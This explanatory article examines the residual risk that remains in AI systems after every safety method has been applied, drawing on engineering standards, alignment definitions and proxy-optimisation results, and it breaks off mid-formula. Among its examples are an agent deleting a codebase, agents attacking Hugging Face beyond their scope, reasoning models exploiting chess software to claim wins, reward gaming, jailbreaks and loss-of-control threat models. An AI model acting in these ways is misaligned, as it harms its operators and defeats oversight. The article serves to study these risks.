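# Residual technical risks in AI systems whose safety methods are fully implemented

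## Residual risk and the main kinds of safety method

Residual risk is the risk that remains in a product or system after people have applied protective measures. In artificial intelligence (AI), the term covers the harm that could still happen after developers have trained, tested, monitored and restricted a system as well as anyone knows how. Most of the vocabulary comes from engineers who faced the same problem long before AI, in cars, reactors and factory machinery. The problem is most serious for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, and for systems that many countries depend on at once.

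### Hazard, risk and what remains

The usual definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), which engineers call Guide 51. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, wrote it for the committees that draft safety standards. It is still current; IEC supplemented it with *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026).

A hazard is a potential source of harm, that is, a condition or event that could lead to injury or damage. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. ISO/IEC break the probability down further, into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm once the event happens. The simplest way to put these together is to multiply:

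risk = P(exposure) × P(event, given exposure) × P(no escape, given the event) × severity

The official definition says only that risk is a "combination", so writing it as a product is a convenience, but it makes clear which term each safety measure reduces. A fence lowers the first term, a better brake the second, and an emergency exit the third. Residual risk is the value of the product after all the measures are in place.

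Seat belts are an everyday example. According to NHTSA's *Occupant Protection in Passenger Vehicles* (2025), a fact sheet from the US road-safety agency, a lap and shoulder belt cuts the risk of fatal injury to people in the front seats of a car by 45 percent. Frontal air bags cut deaths among belted occupants by a further 11 percent. Together, they leave about 49 percent of the original risk (0.55 × 0.89), even when both work as designed. In 2023, 10,816 people died in American passenger vehicles while wearing restraints. Because most people wear belts (observers found 91.9 percent of front-seat occupants wearing them that year), even the reduced risk leads to many deaths.

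Another 10,484 occupants died unrestrained, and whether their deaths count as residual risk depends on whose safety measures are included. Electropedia (2013), the IEC's online vocabulary, distinguishes the risk left after the designer has acted from the risk left after the user has also acted. Unbelted deaths are part of the risk left after a carmaker fits belts, but mostly not part of the risk left for a driver who always wears one. The same ambiguity arises in AI, because the company that trains a model and the bank or hospital that runs it are often different organisations.

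A second ambiguity, which probably matters more, is whether residual risk includes risk nobody has identified. One oil-industry definition in the IADC Lexicon's *Residual Risk* covers only *assessed* risk that remains after full implementation of the controls. An information-security standard also quoted in the Lexicon adds a note that residual risk can contain unidentified risk. People can try to quantify the risk they have assessed, but not the risk from a hazard missing from their list. An absence of past incidents is weak reassurance, since, as ISO/IEC warn drafters, it does not necessarily imply a low risk.

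The word "safe" is still useful, but it is easy to misunderstand. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe system can still have residual risk (how people decide what is tolerable is a separate matter). They advise drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because buyers tend to take "safety" as a guarantee.

### The order in which engineers reduce risk

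Safety engineers prefer to start by designing out the hazard or changing the design to reduce the risk. Where that isn't reasonably possible, they add guards and protective devices. Their last step is to provide warnings, instructions and training for users. ISO/IEC justify this order by citing experience that protection built into the product's design tends to keep working, whereas guards fail or people bypass them, and users ignore instructions. A seat belt falls between the second and third steps because it is a protective device that works only if someone fastens it.

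The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) uses a five-step version. Its *Hierarchy of Controls* ranks elimination first, followed by substitution, engineering controls (such as barriers or ventilation), administrative controls (such as job rotation or training) and personal protective equipment. The first three rank higher because they work without much cooperation from the worker. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the three-step order in discussing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

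Only removing the hazard eliminates the risk entirely, as the multiplication above shows. A guard makes one of the terms smaller. If it stops 99 accidents in 100, a hundredth of the risk remains. A second guard that is equally effective and fails independently of the first reduces that to a ten-thousandth. Further guards can keep reducing the risk, but never to zero. A factory that stops using a toxic chemical eliminates the risk from that chemical because its workers can no longer be exposed to it.

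That zero applies only to the one hazard, however, not to the whole factory. Whatever replaces the chemical may have hazards of its own, so NIOSH asks employers to compare the new risks with the old before they substitute. ISO/IEC state that all products and systems include hazards and therefore some residual risk.

### AGI and planetary-scale systems

Definitions of AGI vary mainly in how capable a system must be to qualify. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's plans, uses as its reference point a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. That is stricter than the ordinary sense given at the start, but the difference has little effect on what follows. The important property is generality, meaning that one system is competent at programming,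 chemistry, negotiation and most other things people do at a desk.

"Planetary-scale system" has no settled definition. Here it means an AI system, or many copies of one, on which many countries' essential services depend at once. An example would be a single model that schedules power stations, screens payments and sorts hospital referrals in forty countries. An AGI need not be planetary-scale, since it could be confined to one laboratory, and a program that only balances electricity grids could be planetary-scale without being general. Generality widens the range of things that can go wrong, while scale mostly raises exposure and severity.

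Some hazards of such systems have little to do with intelligence. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists eight hazardous states in which an AI system and its surroundings could lead to serious losses. Several of these states can occur even when every part is working. In one, the system holds technical permissions that its task does not require. In another, it acts faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene. In a third, the deployment has so many dependencies that nobody can safely shut the system down or return to an earlier version. A planetary-scale system might drift into this third state, since the services that depend on it are the reason for running it.

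### Why removing the hazard is mostly closed off

An engineer can remove the hazard of excess permissions by revoking them. Hazards that consist of the system's own abilities are harder to remove, because the same ability can also be useful. Shah and colleagues worry that an AI system might help a hacker attack critical infrastructure, but they also hope that AI systems will help defenders quickly patch weaknesses in that infrastructure. Both tasks require skill at finding software flaws, so a developer who removed that skill to prevent attacks would also lose the help with patching.

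Researchers have tried more selective methods, called "unlearning", that aim to remove a dangerous capability and leave the rest intact. In 2025 Shah and colleagues judged that removal had "so far remained elusive technically" and might damage good uses too much to be practical. Better techniques could make removal possible, but damage to good uses would be harder to avoid because the wanted and unwanted abilities overlap.

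*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should argue that frontier AI is safe, reaches a similar conclusion from conventional safety engineering. Developers should first try to eliminate a risk, but that may not be possible for systems this complex, so they fall back on reducing it. The paper compares this to a nuclear plant, where some chance of a radiological spill always exists because radioactive material is core to how the plant works. The analogy seems apt for AGI, where the source of the risk may also be part of what makes the system AGI.

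Most jobs don't need an AGI. Much everyday use of chat systems consists of simple factual questions, summaries and brainstorming, which don't require the strongest available model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes many ways to limit a system's autonomy, generality or intelligence, and notes that systems with all three are the hardest to align or control. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) mentions the more drastic option of avoiding independent, general-purpose agency altogether and developing AI purely to help people know and understand things.

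This is good advice for many uses, and it is the nearest thing AI has to elimination, but it has two limits. First, the substitute carries hazards too, because a system that only answers questions can still give a wrong or misleading answer that a person acts on. Second, building the weaker system avoids the risks of AGI by giving up AGI. That may well be the right choice, but it doesn't provide a way to get the general system's benefits without residual risk. The field has also not taken this route. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that frontier systems have become more autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, and that their involvement in crimes such as automated cyberattacks has risen over the same period.

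### The kinds of safety method

Developers usually can't eliminate the risks of an AI system, so they try to reduce them. A safety method is anything people do to lower the chance or severity of harm from an AI system. These methods fall into roughly seven kinds. Shah and colleagues discuss all of them, but mention formal proof only briefly.

- Training towards wanted behaviour uses examples, human judgements and feedback from other AI systems to shape what a model does, including which requests it refuses. Developers use it to lower the chance that the system attempts something harmful in the first place.
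- Testing means trying the system out before and during use. Evaluators measure whether it has dangerous capabilities at all, and "red teams" play the attacker and try to get past the safeguards. The aim is to reduce the chance that a flaw reaches the public unnoticed.
- Inspection of a model's internals, or interpretability, tries to work out what computation produces the behaviour. Its main target is the system that behaves well under test for the wrong reasons. In 2025 Shah and colleagues called the field nascent and not yet able to support such a check.
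- Formal proof establishes mathematically that a system, or some part of it, has a stated property for every input the proof covers. It is meant to reduce the risk from cases that no tester thought to try.
- Monitoring watches a system at work. Typically a cheap automated check reads everything and passes suspicious cases to a more capable model or a person, in the hope of stopping a harmful action before it does its damage.
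- Containment limits what the system can touch. A "sandbox", for instance, is a closed computing environment in which an agent can run programs without reaching anything outside. This mainly lowers severity: in July 2025, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recounts, an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase, which it could not have done from inside a sandbox that held only a copy.
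- Limits on use restrict who may use a system and for what. A developer might open a risky capability only to vetted users, or keep the system out of settings where a single error would be catastrophic. Both reduce exposure.

These methods don't fit neatly into the engineers' three steps. Training changes the product itself, so it counts as a design measure, but it usually leaves the underlying ability in place. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* makes this point about training on human preferences, which leaves some risk of harmful output and of "jailbreaks", prompts that users craft to get around a model's refusals. Monitoring and containment are guards in the ordinary sense. Testing and inspection reduce risk only when somebody acts on the findings. Unlike the other methods, formal proof can in principle reduce the chance of a particular failure to zero, but only for the specified property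 and under the proof's assumptions.

Shah and colleagues write that better oversight and training could be sufficient in principle, but that some holes will remain in practice. They therefore propose layers of defence, with access controls and monitoring designed on the assumption that the model may be untrustworthy.

### Alignment, specification and verification

People also often confuse alignment, specification and verification. An AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants. The principal is the person or body whose instructions or interests the system is there to serve. A specification is a written or formal statement of what the system must and must not do. Verification shows, by proof or exhaustive check, that the system meets its specification.

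In older engineering the last two work well together. ISO/IEC recommend that drafters state requirements as measurable performance, and give the example of a mobile machine that must stop within a set distance from 20 km/h. A tester can measure that distance on a track. There is no comparable measurement for an instruction such as "keep the country supplied with electricity and do nobody any harm".

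Suppose a grid operator uses an AI agent to route power and wants the lights to stay on. The agent is aligned, but no other safety method is in place. Its instructions are one sentence long, and nobody has verified anything. The agent tries to keep the lights on, but it doesn't know that one line needs maintenance, so it sends too much current down that line and burns it out. Shah and colleagues use nearly the same case to illustrate what they call a mistake, in contrast to misalignment, where the system *knowingly* causes harm against its developer's intent.

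Or the operator might have an excellent specification but no other safety method. The specification sets out every limit that matters, with allowances for lines in poor repair. But the agent's training rewarded low fuel costs, so the agent pursues those and disregards the specification, and nobody checks whether it stays within the limits.

Finally, engineers might prove that no line will ever carry more than its rated load. The proof is sound, but an agent that saves fuel by cutting off a whole city still meets this limit, because a line carrying no power is never overloaded. Verification always needs a specification, so this operator has one, but it omits the requirement that the city have electricity.

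## What it means for every safety method to be fully implemented

The operator whose proof held while a city sat in the dark had, in one sense of the phrase, fully implemented a safety method. Someone who says that a developer has fully implemented every safety method could mean any of the following, from the weakest claim to the strongest:

1. The developer carried out every known method as its inventors describe it.
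2. Every method met its own pass mark, such as a maximum failure rate in testing.
3. The system meets its written specification wherever the specification applies.
4. The system always tries to do what its principal wants.
5. No harm occurs.

The order is rough because a stronger claim doesn't always imply the weaker ones. A system that always tries to do what its principal wants can still break its specification by mistake, and a developer who did nothing might cause no harm through luck. The table below therefore treats each claim as if it alone held.

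| What "fully implemented" means | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Every known method carried out as described | A method works badly on this system, or nobody has yet invented one for the hazard |
| Every method meets its pass mark | The mark tolerates some failures, or measures the wrong thing |
| The system meets its specification where it applies | The specification leaves something out or gets it wrong, or a situation falls outside it |
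| The system always tries to do what its principal wants | It misunderstands, lacks a fact or lacks the ability; the principal wants something harmful; other people and systems react badly |
| No harm occurs | Nothing, by definition |

A developer could satisfy the weakest claim today and still know rather little, because some methods, such as inspecting a model's internals, are immature, and following them exactly doesn't make them reliable. Pass marks are more demanding, but somebody has to choose them, and a system can meet a mark of at most one failure in 10,000 trials and still fail once.

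### The objection that no risk remains by definition

The subject can seem contradictory, because a perfect safety method would prevent all the harm it exists to prevent. On this reasoning, if every method were perfect, no risk would remain, and any harm that occurred would mean that some method was imperfect.

The objection depends on what a method "exists to" do. A seat belt exists to hold a person in place during a crash, and a belt that does this perfectly still doesn't save everyone who wears it. This is a contradiction only if the belt exists so that nobody dies, and any belt whose wearer dies was therefore imperfect. The objection is then true, but only because "perfect" now means that no harm occurs, which is the point in dispute. An engineer also can't use that definition to decide what to build, or to tell a perfect belt from an imperfect one before a crash.

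People can slip between meanings of "alignment" in the same way. The forum post *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* separates two of them. "Aimability" means getting an AI system to do what its developer or user intends, good or bad, and "goalcraft" means choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. Evan Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) uses another term, "impact alignment", for an agent that takes no action people would judge bad or dangerous. A perfectly impact-aligned agent takes no harmful actions, more or less by definition, but a perfectly aimable system can do a great deal of harm.

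Gerrit Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects to defining alignment by outcomes. He argues that if people treat every harmful outcome as proof of misalignment, "misalignment" becomes a catch-all for failure and nobody can test for alignment. He imagines that in 2000 an AI system invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By the standards of the time, its action would have looked aligned. If transformers later contributed to severe harm, anyone judging by outcomes would have to call the system misaligned.

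Großmann's remedy is to fix the target in advance, much as negligence law judges an act by what people could have known when they did it. Some real cases easily pass this test, such as the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their intended scope and continued, which is misalignment whether or not any damage followed.

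In a more careful version of the objection, a perfect system always tries to do what its principal wants and always succeeds. This rules out honest mistakes, but not harm that the principal wants or doesn't mind. A defender could add that the principal wishes nobody ill and that no other person or system does any damage, but would then just be listing the conditions for no harm to occur.

### Harm without malfunction

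*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022), a standard for carmakers, would make little sense if the objection were right. It covers harm from cars in which nothing has broken. An older series, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a failed chip or a software bug. According to ISO, engineers who use that series assume that the car's intended behaviour is safe and look for faults that could make the car deviate from it. ISO 21448 covers cases where that assumption is wrong.

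An AI system whose safety methods are fully implemented can still be unsafe in two ways. Its specification may be insufficient. For example, a car can't process an uncommon road sign that its specification left out. The equipment may also have a technical limit that contributes to the danger. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) gives the example of sensors, which have limited range.

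Either weakness can remain in the car for years until a particular circumstance, which ISO calls a triggering condition, exposes it. In ISO's example, a car's emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The components need not be faulty for this to happen. The sign triggers the braking because the system isn't accurate enough at recognising objects.

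ISO sorts driving situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The 2019 version used the words "safe" and "unsafe", and *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) identifies the explicit treatment of unknown, unsafe situations as that version's original part. The other three groups are easier to deal with. Safe situations, known or unknown, need no remedy. Engineers can study a known unsafe situation, such as low sun blinding a camera, and change the design, but they can't do this for one they don't know about.

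*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) says that engineers have to show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown dangerous situations is low enough. Engineers also search for these situations deliberately, for instance by randomly varying test conditions, so that they can add some of them to the list of known ones. One common situation can carry more risk than a thousand rare ones, so a system with fewer dangerous situations isn't necessarily safer.

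The stated goal of this work is to argue that the residual risk is "sufficiently low". *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes how developers set acceptance criteria for that risk, show that the car meets them, and then monitor cars on the road to check whether the estimate they made at release was accurate. The criteria can explicitly allow for failure. For example, one of ISO's illustrations permits one hazardous behaviour of a certain severity in a set number of parking manoeuvres. A carmaker can therefore comply fully with the standard and still expect some harm.

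The part of the standard on unknown situations is also the least settled. According to the 2023 literature review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (SOTIF is the standard's usual abbreviation), ISO suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but none for measuring how many hazardous situations exist or how often they occur. ISO has listed the standard as due for revision since October 2025.

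The distinction between a fault and a harmful design applies to AI in general, but the testing method applies less well. A motorway autopilot has a stated domain, perhaps dry motorways below a certain speed, and engineers can sample the situations inside it. An AGI would have no such boundary. The closest equivalent in ISO's scheme is a fully automated car, whose domain is "unlimited". ISO 21448 also excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse, which matter a great deal for AI systems.

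### Where alignment researchers draw the line

Alignment researchers mostly aim for something short of "no harm occurs", though they differ on how far short. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Paul Christiano (2018) calls an AI system aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. In a later interview with the AI risk research podcast AXRP (2021), he called this, more specifically, "intent alignment". Christiano compares the system to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible but misunderstands an instruction, fails to foresee a side effect, or doesn't realise that the operator would mind it. The assistant might even build an unaligned AI system while trying to build an aligned one. Because the definition considers only motive, more knowledge would make such an assistant better at the job but no more aligned.

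In Christiano's smallest example, a system buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. He calls this aligned behaviour, because the system was trying to get what the operator wanted and was wrong about what that was. He accepts that a broader definition is defensible, but he thinks the errors it would also cover are much less urgent than bad motives and probably need different techniques.

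Because the definition is so narrow, a system could have a thoroughly wrong picture of what its principal wants, pursue that picture in good faith, and still count as aligned. Its behavior might look much like that of a system pursuing something else. Christiano himself calls the definition extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system.

In *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, Boaz Barak (2025) says a developer has solved technical alignment when its AI systems do their best, in all situations, to follow the intent as well as the words of their instructions, and when people can question or inspect the systems and get a faithful account of what they did and why. Christiano's definition has no such honesty requirement, although an operator would presumably want one. Barak does not require that the systems love humanity or be unable to carry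 out harmful instructions. He believes technical alignment in this sense can be solved, but lists dangers that would remain, including arms races and mass surveillance.

Barak also expects better and better approximations rather than "100% guarantees". He compares alignment with cryptography, which he regards as solved because the attacker's chance of success falls exponentially as the key gets longer, so a modest increase in the defender's effort defeats an enormous increase in the attacker's. Real systems still get hacked because programmers make mistakes and it is hard to specify what "secure" means. Barak says that nobody yet knows how the reliability of alignment will improve with the computing power spent on it. If it improves slowly, the success of cryptography gives much less reason to expect reliable alignment.

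Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, defines "loss of control" as a future in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their designers nor their users intended, and end up as the dominant actors on the planet. He considers the alignment problem solved if people avoid this outcome, build superintelligent agents (systems vastly better than people at almost every mental task), gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and can safely get the agents' best work out of them. If people avoid loss of control without building such agents, they have "avoided" the problem. If they build the agents but can safely use them only for limited tasks, they have "handled" it.

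Carlsmith's test doesn't require the agents to have good motives. An agent with imperfect values that works safely because it has no attractive way to misbehave could pass his test but fail Christiano's. His test also doesn't require safety to last. One company could solve the problem in his sense while a rogue system from a less careful company was already at large, and he says that solving it is not enough on its own. Harm that people intend also falls outside his definition, so an AI general that invades a neighbouring country on a dictator's orders has not gone rogue.

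A system that made a single mistake like the apples would pass all three tests. Christiano excuses the error outright. Barak asks for a system's best effort but also expects it to apply people's intent reasonably in new situations, so repeated errors of this kind would count against it. The wrong fruit matters little to Carlsmith because nobody has lost control of anything. None of the three treats a solution as a guarantee that nobody will be harmed.

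### What Großmann claims

Großmann's title seems to contradict Barak directly. He argues against the belief that people can solve alignment once and for all, after which AI development is safe. He finds this belief in a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants development to stop until people have solved the problem. His three claims don't use the five readings above, but they bear on them in different ways.

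Großmann first argues that alignment with human values or intentions has no single, fixed target. People disagree about what they want, and their wants are hard to discover and change over time. AI systems may help to change them, which he calls "performative target shift". Judging alignment by consequences also requires facts that may not exist yet. In one example, an AI system helps a drug company improve the way a protein binds to its target, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Then a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same help could now aid an attacker. The argument is strongest when the target is "do what humanity wants" and weaker when it is "do what this hospital's pharmacist wants", although even the pharmacist may be unsure.

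Großmann's claim that alignment is not solvable applies even after someone has fixed a target. He argues that nobody can, in general, build or certify a system that meets the target under open-ended conditions. He cites theorems about the limits of verification, the weaknesses of monitoring, and the fact that training uses a finite number of examples. He also describes a model that is allowed to write a secure chat program but not to attack software. The model finds an unknown flaw in a widely used code library and avoids it, and the unusual workaround shows an observant reader where the flaw is. If Großmann is right, no developer can guarantee that a general system always meets its specification or always tries to do what its principal wants. He accepts that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives in restricted settings. He also does not deny that developers can carry out every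 known method and meet every pass mark, but he thinks that important failures would get through anyway.

Großmann also claims that alignment would not be enough. Even if each system satisfies an agreed specification and is aligned in some reasonable sense, he argues, many such systems can still cause harm together when they interact with one another and with institutions, because alignment "does not compose". He cites experiments in which groups of AI agents behaved worse than single agents, but concedes that none of them established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The experiments therefore show that ordinary safety training doesn't reliably carry over to groups, but not that aligned systems can cause harm together.

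A truly aligned agent would probably try to avoid collective harm if its principal cared about it. But the agent would have to foresee the harm, and other agents would have principals who wanted other things. These points don't really depend on the experiments.

Großmann answers several objections himself:

- Some philosophers would align AI with principles that come out of a fair process, so that nobody has to find the one correct set of values. He thinks this is more plausible, but that it moves the difficulty to deciding which process is fair.
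- "Guaranteed Safe AI" is a proposal to combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier to produce quantitative guarantees. Großmann replies that the guarantees depend on the specification and the world model, and that an accurate model of an open, changing environment is a lot to assume.
- Approximate alignment may be good enough. He agrees for many applications, but argues that rare failures can add up over millions of uses and spread from system to system.
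- AI may be a "normal technology", whose effects people and institutions will control. He agrees that they mediate its effects, but expects institutions themselves to change in response to AI, which can create new risks.
- Alignment may only be meant to prevent catastrophes. His answer is that this assumes people can identify catastrophic risks in advance.

The last reply goes too far as an answer to Carlsmith, who defines in advance the catastrophe he worries about and thinks typical cases would be flagrant. Großmann is more convincing about catastrophes that build up from many small changes.

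Großmann's reply about approximate alignment matters most, because it is where he and Barak really differ. Barak never claimed a guarantee, so a proof that alignment can't be guaranteed doesn't refute him. He wants "multiple 9's of reliability" (99.9 percent, 99.99 percent and so on) before anyone deploys AI where failure would be serious. Whether that is enough depends on how many nines developers can reach, how often people use the system and how much damage one failure can do. Neither Großmann nor Barak gives figures for these.

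### One system under all five readings

Suppose sixty health ministries run an AI system that decides every week how to share out 500 scarce medicines. Its principal is the ministries' joint board, which wants patients in the member countries to get treatment. Its specification requires each country's share of a medicine to be proportional to the number of cases the country reports.

Developers can carry out every known safety method as described and still miss an error. For example, the developers of a system that fills vaccine orders might have trained it carefully, attacked it with forged orders and set up a monitor. But one country orders vaccine in vials of ten doses, and the system mistakes the number of vials for the number of doses. No tester thought of this case and the monitor doesn't flag it, so the country gets a tenth of the vaccine it needs.

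Suppose the system has also met its pass marks, one of which allows at most one allocation in 10,000 to be wrong by more than half. It makes 60 × 500 × 52 = 1.56 million allocations a year, so it could make about 156 of these errors every year and still pass.

A system that met its specification exactly would make none of those errors. But if a flood closed the clinics in one country, fewer cases would be diagnosed and reported, and the system would cut the country's share, as the specification requires. In ISO's terms, the specification would be insufficient and the flood would be the triggering condition. This unsafe situation is unknown until someone thinks of floods, and then the board can amend the rule.

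An aligned system might not need the amendment. It infers that the board would want to supply the flooded country, and sends insulin. But it relies on a week-old report that the port's cold store has power, and the insulin spoils. The system was aligned in Christiano's sense throughout. If it also met Barak's definition, it would tell the board what it had done and why, which would help with the next shipment but not help the patients waiting for this one.

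The board could even have all four at once: every method carried out, every mark met, a specification that now covers vials, floods and cold stores, and a system whose goals match the board's. The board wants its members' patients treated, so the system buys antibiotics on the open market and outbids a country that isn't a member, whose hospitals then run short.

The remaining claim is that no harm occurs. Suppose that 12 million patients need a drug and the factories have made 10 million courses of it. Two million patients will go without, however the system divides the supply. If going without counts as harm, improving the AI system's allocations can't make the claim true, though producing more of the drug might. If it doesn't count, the board has to decide which losses the system is responsible for and which alternative allocation to measure them against. It could decide, for example,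 that no country may receive less than it did before the system existed, but that rule would again be a specification.

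## Gaps between the written specification and what people want

The medicine system cut supplies to a flooded country without breaking any rule, because its specification used reported cases as a stand-in for need. A measurable stand-in that developers train or tell a system to increase is called a proxy. In most years reported cases follow need closely enough to be useful, but they stopped doing so when the flood closed the clinics. A ministry that wants more medicine can also make the proxy inaccurate by overreporting cases.

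Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives the example of an AI agent in a boat-racing video game that earned points at checkpoints and learned to circle endlessly collecting them instead of finishing the race. More recently, researchers told reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 to beat a chess program. The models often exploited flaws in the game's software to register a win once they judged the opponent too strong.

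A proxy can be wrong because it omits something people care about, or because developers estimated it from limited data. Reported cases omit patients who never reach a clinic, and counting reported cases more accurately wouldn't help those patients. Suppose the ministries instead train the system on doctors' judgements of need, all from dry years. The target is now right, but the system may learn a rule that agrees with the doctors on every example but fails in a flood. Maier and colleagues describe an image classifier that learned to associate insects with foliage and could then miss insects on unusual backgrounds. An omission remains until somebody notices it, whereas more data reduces an estimation error, though no finite sample covers every situation.

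Developers of modern chat systems collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a second model to predict those choices, and use its predictions as the reward. This can introduce two errors. The second model learns from only a sample of choices, so it may mispredict others, and the choices don't reflect anything the raters couldn't see. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 research papers, found that most of the papers never define "values" and use preferences as a stand-in.

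Writing everything down is not a realistic alternative. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions with legal contracts, which are routinely incomplete because a complete one would be impossible or too costly to write. Known techniques also can't implement some rewards. A forum post, *alignment is proven tractable* (2026), replies that people couldn't convey their intent to a computer ten years ago and now they can. This is partly right, since a current language model would know that King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, still wanted to eat. But the system also has to act on what it understands, and the chess-playing models didn't, though they presumably knew what it means to win at chess.

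### When optimising a proxy lowers true value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when leaving something out of a proxy does harm, which isn't always the case. In the paper's model, people value L attributes of the world and want more of each, but a shared limit on resources prevents them from having unlimited amounts of everything. The designer gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to push the proxy towards its maximum.

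Suppose a city has 10 units of money to divide between hospitals (x) and water treatment (y), and the true value of a division is

value = ln x + ln y, with x + y = 10

Because of the logarithms, each extra unit adds less than the one before, and having almost none of either is disastrous. An AI system sets the budget using a proxy that counts only x.

| Hospitals (x) | Water (y) | True value |
|---|---|---|
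| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |
| 9.9999 | 0.0001 | −6.91 |

If the city starts at (2, 8), the proxy and the true value rise together until x = 5, so a trial that ended there would show only improvement. Beyond that point, each further gain for hospitals is smaller than the loss from reducing y. Since x can't exceed 10, ln x never rises above about 2.30, while ln y falls without limit as y approaches 0.

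Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute people value will eventually push true value below any given level, if two conditions hold. The first is, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level. (Formally, the set of feasible states worth at least that much must be compact.) The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If ln x and ln y are treated as the attributes, the city meets both conditions exactly, because the logarithms can fall without limit and spending can't.

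The result would be different under other conditions. If the true value were x + y, a unit spent on hospitals would fully replace a unit spent on water, and the total would stay at 10 however the system divided the money. If a law required at least 1 unit for water, the value would stop falling at 2.20. Such a minimum protects the city even when the system's designer forgets about water, provided someone else has thought to require it.

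*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) gives the example of a recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of these the proxy included, total value eventually fell below its starting point. However, the researchers chose the value function themselves, and NeurIPS's meta-review recorded doubts about how well the results apply to current real-world settings. The paper's theorem also concerns what happens eventually, and a real system might stop long before then.

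### Proxies that pass an alignment test

The model leaves out proxies that list everything but in a simplified form. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, credit Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, with pointing out this limitation. Cross and colleagues suppose that researchers train an agent until its values pass some test of similarity to human values, and then let it optimise the world. They call the agent's values catastrophic if unlimited optimisation brings human value to its lowest possible level, whatever optimisation method the agent uses, and partly catastrophic if it brings human value down to some chosen level or below.

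One test limits how often the agent and people may disagree about the value of a state. In the paper's example, an agent controls two railway switches, which have four settings between them. People rate the settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The agent gives the same ratings except that it rates the crash 1.0, so it would pass any test that allows disagreement on a quarter of the states. In general, if people consider no state perfect, an agent with catastrophic values can pass any test that allows even one wrong rating. Twenty switches would have 1,048,576 settings, so the test would have to rule out even a single disagreement among more than a million states. If people consider some states perfect, the test can usually allow as many wrong ratings as there are perfect states, but no more.

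Another test, for worlds that vary continuously, requires that the agent's ratings have only a small probability of being off by more than a small tolerance. Some catastrophic values pass however small the probability and tolerance are. The proof takes human values and, among other changes, adds a very narrow spike at the worst state. Random sampling would rarely land on the spike, but a powerful optimiser would end up there.

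An agent that passes the remaining test is guaranteed to care about every attribute people care about and to always prefer more of each, but it can still trade them off badly. Partly catastrophic values can pass the test exactly when people would hate some "frontier" state, which is a state where no attribute can improve without another getting worse. For example, a restaurant agent that cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

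In the city budget example, the outcome depends heavily on the form of the proxy. The proxy 2x + y includes both services, but since x + y = 10, it equals 10 + x, so the system spends everything on hospitals. The proxy 2 ln x + ln y also gives hospitals double weight, but with it the system spends about 6.67 on hospitals and 3.33 on water. That division is worth 3.10, nearly as much as the best one.

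Cross and colleagues say they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that they are likely. They describe their spiked example as not particularly natural, and expect that most natural proxies that pass a strict test would be well aligned. Estimating the risk would require knowing how likely training is to produce each set of values, which they don't attempt to determine. Their results therefore refute the claim that an agent *must* be safe because it passed such a test, but are little help in judging how much to worry about any particular agent.

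Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to make its objective safe. They consider objectives that judge outcomes and ignore how the agent achieved them. Under their assumptions, the information required, in bits, is at least

(1/p) × D

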